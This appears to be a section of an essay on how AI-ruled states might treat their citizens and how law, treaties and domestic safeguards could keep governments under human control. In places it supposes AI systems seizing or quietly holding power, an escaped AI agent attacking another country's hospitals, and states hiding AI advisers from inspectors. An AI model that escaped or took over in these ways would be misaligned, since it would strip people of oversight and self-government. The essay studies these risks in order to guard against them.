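Suppose that two AI-run states start out equal and could each grow by 10% a year. The first reinvests everything. The second spends one percentage point of that growth on its citizens, so it grows by 9%. After 50 years, the first is larger by a factor of

(1.10 / 1.09)^50 ≈ 1.6

This is slightly more than the gap between the German and French economies. If the two states grow by 30% and 20% instead, the first becomes about 55 times as large as the second, roughly the gap between the United States and the United Arab Emirates.

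The second state falls so far behind because it gives up ten percentage points of growth every year. If it grew by 29% instead of 20%, the first state, growing by 30%, would be only about 1.5 times as large after 50 years.

These figures also assume that citizens always receive the same share of output, so they grow richer along with the state. A state could instead give them a fixed amount every year. The table shows how many times larger the first state would be after 50 years in each case.

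| What the second state gives up in the first year | Citizens keep getting the same share | Citizens keep getting the same amount |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point of 10% growth | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 10 points of 30% growth | 55 | 1.5 |

A fast-growing state could therefore support a stable population at a fixed standard of living without falling far behind its rivals. Most of the gap would open early, when the state was small and its citizens took a larger share of what it produced. Rulers would be most tempted to cut spending on people in those years. If they did, people might die before the time when supporting them would cost almost nothing.

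A ruler that is falling behind is in danger only if a larger rival can conquer it. Soldiers have a rule of thumb that an attacker needs three times the defender's strength. If strength matched the size of the economy, the state growing by 9% would be safe from its 10% rival for about 120 years, but the state growing by 20% would be safe from its 30% rival for less than 14. A state that gave its citizens a fixed amount would never fall that far behind in either case. Generous states could also defend each other. After 50 years, two states growing by 9% would still be larger together than the 10% state.

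The rulers could also agree to each spend at least a certain share of their output on people. If all of them spent the same share, none would fall behind. But each would gain by secretly spending less. An agreement to limit competition could also leave people out. In another of Critch's stories, three automated organisations that cover the Earth with factories avoid a conflict by dividing the planet and the space above it into three sectors, but humanity still dies out.

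A single world ruler could be more generous than any of several competing rulers, because it would have no rivals to keep up with. But it would also have no outside reason to be generous, so people's welfare would depend entirely on what it valued. Under several rulers, welfare would also depend on how hard they had to compete.

### Whether people could leave

If people can move, rulers may treat them well to attract or keep them. This works best when the rulers need them. More than 2.5 million people left East Germany between 1949 and 1961, and the government built the Berlin Wall largely to stop the loss of workers. An AI ruler that got nothing from its citizens might have no reason to keep them, so threatening to leave would not win them better treatment.

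They would also need somewhere to go. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights recognizes a right to leave any country but no general right to enter another. A ruler whose economy didn't need workers would have no selfish reason to admit refugees. It could probably afford to take in a great many once it was rich enough, so admission would depend on whether it cared about them.

Automated borders could make escape much harder. Refugees have often relied on a guard who took a bribe, looked away or disobeyed an order. On 9 November 1989, an officer at one Berlin crossing opened the gate to a growing crowd without clear permission from his superiors. An automated system would open a gate only if its ruler's instructions or its own judgement allowed this. It could also detect people selling their belongings or studying maps, and stop them before they set out.

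Even people who managed to leave an AI-ruled country might gain little. If copies of one AI system ruled both their old country and their new one, life might be much the same in each. Two different rulers might agree to return each other's refugees, as human governments sometimes do. People also can't compare countries properly if their ruler controls everything they read about the rest of the world.

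Still, some of these barriers might fail in some places, and one secure and generous state would be enough to save many people. Under a single world ruler, they would have no foreign state to flee to.

### The right to rule

A ruler might treat people well and still have no right to govern them. *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), by the philosopher John Danaher, uses "algocracy" to mean a system of government in which algorithms organise the information behind decisions and limit how people can take part. Danaher argues that public decision-making is legitimate only if people can take part in it and understand it, and that growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy by making both harder. He says he doesn't mean machines seizing power, but his objection applies even more strongly to AI rule.

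Danaher's example is an Amazon warehouse where software puts each item wherever there is space. The workers know that this saves room, but they can't find anything without the software's directions. Danaher thinks that when a system has power over people, knowing its general purpose isn't enough. If an algorithm selects someone for a tax investigation, that person should be able to examine and challenge the factors behind the choice, not just be told that the algorithm is good at finding tax evaders. Secrecy laws can prevent this, and machine-learning systems often can't explain their own results. Even a system that could explain its results might depend on many others that couldn't.

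Having several AI rulers would help people a little, because they could compare their government's results with those of its neighbours. A rival's AI might also be able to explain a decision that no person could follow, but people would then have to trust a foreign power with its own reasons to mislead them.

One reply is that good results can justify a government. *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence* (Sætra, 2020) argues that few activities suit AI better than politics, which involves complex problems and huge amounts of information. Danaher partly agrees. He thinks algorithms could catch more tax evaders and might treat minorities more fairly than biased officials do, so he sees a difficult trade-off. But Sætra's defence depends on people keeping control of society's basic goals and having a backup if the AI fails. A state that met those conditions would not be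 AI-ruled in the sense used here.

Arguments from results can also support conclusions that their supporters don't want. Some reformers want to replace elected parliaments with single-issue legislatures. Slater (2025) points out in *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI* that their argument, if it works, could also support handing decisions to advanced AI. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) separates legitimacy from accuracy and efficiency. Governing well would not by itself give an AI the right to govern, just as a stranger who would invest your savings better than you do has no right to take them.

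Asimov's story is a harder test for anyone who thinks good results are enough. Sorota's *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI* describes how the story's Machines bring unprecedented peace and prosperity by silently steering the economy. Most people would be well off, but few would know there was anything to object to, because the Machines don't tell the public what is being sacrificed to keep things that way.

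In *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, Volkov (2025) questions Danaher's argument on different grounds. He thinks opacity makes a government illegitimate only when it leads to violations of what the government owes the public. A minister who hides her reasons wrongs the citizens to whom she owes an explanation, but a machine may not owe anyone anything in that sense. Volkov concludes that critics of AI rule need a better argument, not that AI rule would be legitimate. They could blame the people who put the machine in charge, since those people did owe the public an explanation and made it impossible to give one.

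Consent might justify AI rule even if nobody understood it. *AI and the Social Contract* (Chung and Schiff, 2025) distinguishes explicit, tacit and hypothetical consent. Hypothetical consent is what people would agree to under suitable conditions, and it is the easiest to claim because a ruler can always say that reasonable people would have accepted its rule. A very persuasive AI ruler could probably also convince reasonable people to accept it.

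Tacit consent depends on whether people can leave. John Locke thought that people who live in a country and enjoy its protection have tacitly agreed to obey its government. David Hume replied that a poor man who can't afford to leave has no more agreed than a man who was carried aboard a ship asleep and can escape only by jumping into the sea. Under a single world ruler, nobody would have another country to move to. Several rulers could claim tacit consent only if their people knew about other countries and could move to them in practice.

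Explicit consent would require something like a referendum. The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025) reports a worry that people whose democracies are failing may welcome rule by algorithm too quickly, without securing any way to challenge its decisions. Suppose 70% of voters approved an AI government in 2040. By 2090 most of those voters would be dead, and their grandchildren would never have voted on it. A new vote every ten years would solve this only if a "no" could remove the system, but a state whose voters could do that would not be AI-ruled.

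## What laws and agreements could keep such a world governable?

Voters can dismiss an AI system only if the law gives them that right and the state can function without the system. International law guarantees neither condition. Its rules on statehood, responsibility and treaties date from a time when nobody expected a government without people in it, and most of these rules would let other countries go on dealing with an AI-ruled state as before.

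### An AI-ruled state in international law

Under the Montevideo Convention (1933), a state needs a permanent population, a defined territory, a government and the capacity to enter into relations with other states. Only countries in the Americas joined the convention, but lawyers everywhere use its four criteria. An AI-ruled state could easily meet the first two. The text doesn't require the government to consist of people, though the drafters surely assumed it would.

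Under settled law, a state doesn't vanish when its government changes or even collapses. Somalia had no effective central government for most of the two decades after 1991 but remained a member of the United Nations. A country that slid into AI rule would therefore still be a state, though other countries might refuse to deal with its rulers. After the Taliban took Kabul in 2021, for example, the UN let an envoy of the overthrown government keep Afghanistan's seat for years. An AI that ruled behind a human president would probably avoid that problem.

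Scholars' opinions matter more on the fourth criterion. In *The Creation of States in International Law*, James Crawford treats independence as central to statehood. Most countries refused to recognise Manchukuo, which Japan set up in north-eastern China in 1932, because they saw it as a Japanese puppet. A state that takes its decisions from a foreign supplier's AI looks similar, but Manchukuo was new, and existing states get more benefit of the doubt. The judge Dionisio Anzilotti wrote in 1931 that a state's obligations, however heavy, don't end its independence unless they put it under another state's legal authority. By that test, Albania could contract with a Californian company to run its whole government and still be independent.

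The rules on blame are clearer. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed its articles on state responsibility in 2001. Courts treat many of them as binding custom, though they aren't a treaty. Under the articles, a state is responsible for what its organs do, even when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions. If an army's AI unlawfully sinks a neighbour's ferry, the army's state owes compensation whether or not anyone ordered the attack.

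The AI's own legal status is less clear. In its commentary, the commission describes an organ as a natural or legal person, such as an official or a department, and software is currently neither. The simplest answer is to treat the AI as equipment and attribute its acts to the ministry using it. A government that had lost control of its AI might plead force majeure, which excuses a state when an irresistible force makes it impossible to meet its obligations. But the excuse fails if the state accepted the risk of losing control, and a state that had handed its army to an AI system would struggle to deny accepting that risk.

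If an AI governing a country caused harm, its supplier's home government would generally be responsible only if that government had directed or controlled the act, and courts set a demanding test for that. The country governed by the AI might therefore have to pay for damage caused by an update it never saw, and its citizens would fund the payment through their taxes even though they had no way to stop the decisions that led to it. The International Criminal Court can try only natural persons, so it couldn't try the AI, and a figurehead who didn't understand the orders he signed might lack the intent that most war crimes require.

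Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a negotiator normally needs "full powers" to sign a treaty. This is a document in which the state names a person to represent it, and presidents, prime ministers and foreign ministers don't need one. On an ordinary reading, "person" means a human being, so an AI system couldn't sign a treaty in its own name. This would hardly hinder an AI ruler, which could negotiate every clause and have a foreign minister sign. A state can also confirm an unauthorised signature afterwards.

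An AI ruler's agreements might still bind a country after people regained control of it. In a 1923 arbitration, William Howard Taft held that Federico Tinoco, a dictator who had actually governed Costa Rica, could bind the country even though some governments had never recognised him. The Vienna Convention lets a state escape a treaty if another negotiating state tricked it into signing or bribed its representative, but it has no similar provision for a state deceived by its own adviser.

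### Limits a state can set for itself

International law protects a state no matter who runs it, so domestic law has to keep people in charge. Legislators could start by listing the decisions that only people may make, such as starting a war, suspending an election, dismissing a judge and choosing which AI system the state uses. Putting the list in the constitution would also make it harder for a country to openly choose an AI ruler.

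Neither a list nor the Albanian court's ruling on Diella does much about competitive delegation, in which ministers sign whatever the system proposes. European data-protection law offers a partial remedy by restricting decisions based solely on automated processing. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be such a decision if lenders rely heavily on it. By the same reasoning, a system's ranking of bids would count as its decision if officials nearly always accepted it, no matter who signed the contract.

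Most items on the list would put a state at little disadvantage, even against rivals with no such list, because a decision such as dismissing a judge can take a week without weakening the state's defence. The disadvantage is much greater when minutes matter. A state could exempt missile defences, some of which can already fire automatically, and still reserve the decision to attack for humans.

Reserving decisions for people achieves little if they can't govern without the system, so a state needs to test regularly whether they can. An inspectorate could pick a ministry at random, disconnect its AI for a week, and check whether, for example, pensions still went out and how many were wrong. A ministry that failed would have to rebuild its staff before delegating anything more. These tests are the most direct way to slow competitive delegation. They also help against the other routes, since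 people who can run the state without an AI have less to fear from dismissing it.

If each of 40 ministries kept 500 trained people in reserve at $100,000 a year each, the total cost would be $2 billion a year, or 0.4% of the budget of a government that spends $500 billion. A rival without such a reserve would save about that much, which is unlikely to decide a war. The reserve staff would need regular practice, though. The US Naval Academy resumed lessons in navigating by the stars in 2015, years after dropping them, partly because an enemy might disrupt satellite navigation.

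Having several AI suppliers protects best against a small group seizing power. Suppose a plotter has a 20% chance of corrupting any one supplier's system. If the army, the police and the treasury all use the same system, he has a 20% chance of controlling all three. If they use three different systems, his chance is below 1%, provided that the systems don't share a flaw and he can't bribe someone who has access to them all. Using several suppliers requires extra engineering and leaves some ministries with a slightly worse model, though the state could keep the best one for cyber defence.

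Auditors are the main protection against hidden influence over officials, because the officials don't notice it. Auditors would need their own experts, access to the model and its logs, and an employer other than the ministers they check. They could put the same question to the system in the names of ten different ministers and see whether its advice changed to suit each one. But an auditor who can read everything the defence ministry's AI knows is an attractive target for foreign spies. A foreign supplier might also refuse to let auditors examine its best model, leaving the state to choose between a weaker model and an unaudited one.

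The last limit is an expiry date, an old way to control a useful but dangerous institution. The English Bill of Rights of 1689 banned a standing army in peacetime without Parliament's consent. For nearly two centuries, Parliament gave that consent through Mutiny Acts, usually for a year at a time. A delegation to AI could similarly lapse every four years unless parliament renewed it. That would interrupt competitive delegation and stop voters who chose an AI government from binding later generations.

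However, a parliament with no alternative will always renew. Expiry dates therefore work only alongside the tests, and members should see the latest results before they vote. The dates also have drawbacks. Suppliers will charge more for a contract that might end, and a rival could provoke a crisis in the week of the vote.

A ruler who already controls the police can cancel all these safeguards, so a state has to adopt them early, when many people will think they are unnecessary.

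### What the United States and China have agreed

A state can adopt most domestic limits alone without much disadvantage. Limiting its military AI alone may leave it weaker than its rivals, which gives them a reason to adopt such limits together. In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the White House's wording.

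Earlier talks between the United States and China had gone badly. At a meeting in Switzerland that year, Chinese officials dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that China naturally sees any American proposal for limits as a trap.

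The published text of the Lima commitment covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, though the newspaper describes it as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control. An AI system could still analyse the radar data, conclude that an attack was under way and recommend a response. A president with ten minutes to decide might then do little more than approve the recommendation. The commitment is also a political statement, not a treaty, and provides for no inspections.

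In late 2025 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications, calling for people to keep control of such systems. The resolution isn't binding, and most nuclear-armed states voted against it or abstained.

Washington and Beijing returned to the subject in the spring of 2026 because both were alarmed by what Anthropic's Mythos model could do to computer networks. In September, after Xi's state visit to Washington, they announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are almost identical, except that the American one calls the topic of the dialogue "super intelligence".

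The dialogue is part of the two countries' trade talks. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, lead it and have held a first session, according to a Chinese ministry statement in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. This means that senior officials who can make bargains are discussing AI risks, but a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt the dialogue when it is needed.

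Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, set out in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* what an incident channel requires besides a telephone line. Each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two would then need to agree on which incidents were serious enough to pass on, and would probably need technical staff to handle them. He thought one likely trigger was an AI agent that broke into computers in the other country. A week before the leaders met again in November, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quoted Bessent as saying that he also expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that public statements still didn't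 explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

A working channel between governments could prevent an accidental war. If an American AI agent escaped and began shutting down Chinese hospitals, Washington could tell Beijing that it had lost control of the agent and explain how to stop it. Beijing would still have to decide whether to believe this, because a government that had ordered the attack would send the same message. Regular warnings about small incidents might help, since each side could check them and learn how far to trust the other.

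President Donald Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed it would be good to have at least "minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day Bessent described a more specific agreement about military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying both that humans should always be involved in any military decision AI makes and that no "major military operation" should start without a human. A drone that chose its own target in a border skirmish would break the first rule but perhaps not the second.

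Xi spoke in more general terms, calling for AI to always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Udinmwen noted on 28 November, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), that neither government had explained how the military understanding would work. United Daily News had reported that the next session of the dialogue was due on 27 November, but there is no known public account of its results.

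None of these agreements limits how much of its civilian government either country can hand to AI. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thought September's results might already be close to the most that US-China relations would allow. He argued that China is close enough behind the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder.

### Counting chips and watching cabinets

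A treaty limiting delegation to AI would need a definition of delegation that both sides read the same way and some visible sign of a violation. Inspectors would need access to that sign, and the other side would need enough time to respond before the violator benefited from cheating.

Chips meet these conditions fairly well. Few factories make the advanced ones, each chip can carry a serial number, and a large data centre is hard to hide. If a state declares 100,000 chips but has secretly moved 1% of them elsewhere, inspectors who ask to see 300 chips, chosen at random by serial number, have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing.

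Now suppose a state promises its ministers will make all cabinet decisions themselves, but lets an AI system make 1% of them. Inspectors who check 300 decisions will find a minister's signature on every one. A larger sample wouldn't help, because a minister's signature looks the same whether or not she thought about what she was signing.

Advising a cabinet also takes little computing. One server might be enough, and a state could hide it in a cupboard. No government would let a rival's inspectors listen to its ministers discuss a war. Even an inspector in the room would see only that the ministers accepted a recommendation, not whether they felt able to refuse it. A state could also start or stop cheating overnight, whereas a secret data centre takes many months to build. Sabotage, the threat behind Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, wouldn't help either, because bombing a large data centre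 needn't affect a small server hidden elsewhere.

Human control of nuclear weapons is nearly as hard to check. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a partly automatic system for ordering retaliation if an attack killed its leaders. By most accounts, officers in a bunker still had to give the final order. The outside world learned about the system only in the 1990s.

A treaty could instead test whether people can still govern. Foreign inspectors could choose ministries at random and watch them work with the AI disconnected, as in the domestic tests. If only ten of a state's 40 ministries could manage without it, the chance that three chosen at random would all pass is about 1%. The inspectors would need to see very few secrets, and a state could not rebuild its staff quickly enough to fool them.

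This kind of test would not show how much a government used AI from day to day, so it couldn't enforce a limit on delegation itself. Testing an army this way would also be dangerous, because a state that disconnected its air defences would show its rivals when to attack. Tax offices and pension agencies are safer places to start. An enforcer built by the rivals' AI systems might watch armies more discreetly, but people would have to trust the enforcer.

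### Cheating, unfairness and lost gains

Some states will cheat, as they have under earlier treaties. The United States accused Russia of breaking the 1987 treaty that banned their ground-launched medium-range missiles, and withdrew from it in 2019. By then the two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles under inspection, so an agreement can be worth having even if it eventually fails. A limit on delegation to AI would be less reliable, because a minister could start following an AI system's instructions immediately, while rebuilding missiles takes years. Cheating by rivals matters less for domestic safeguards, since trained reserve staff make a state safer even if its rivals have none.

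Limits might also favour the countries already ahead. A freeze on chips would suit the United States, which has most of the world's AI computing power, and would confirm Beijing's suspicion that such limits are a trap. Many countries have a similar complaint about the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets five states keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to all other members. Rules on human control are fairer in this respect, because they restrict the leading country at least as much as any other.

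They would still be hardest on poor states. A treasury with 50 economists can't keep 20 of them in reserve. Richer states could pay for a regional pool of officials trained to run several countries' payments by hand. This would be in their own interest, since a neighbour that can't dismiss a rival's AI threatens them too.

Another objection is that people often govern badly. If an AI system makes fewer mistakes on disability claims than human officials do, every claim reserved for an official may cost someone money they were owed. This is a good argument against reserving a long list of decisions for people, but a much weaker one against keeping reserve staff who take over from the AI only when something goes wrong.

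Suppose a bad outcome from AI rule would cost a country the equivalent of 20 years of government spending. Reserve staff who cost 0.4% of the annual budget would be worth it if they cut the chance of that outcome by one in 5,000 each year. Nobody can measure a risk that small, and someone who thought AI rule practically impossible could reasonably object to the expense. But the staff would also be useful in an ordinary breakdown, like the 18 days when Fable 5 was unavailable.
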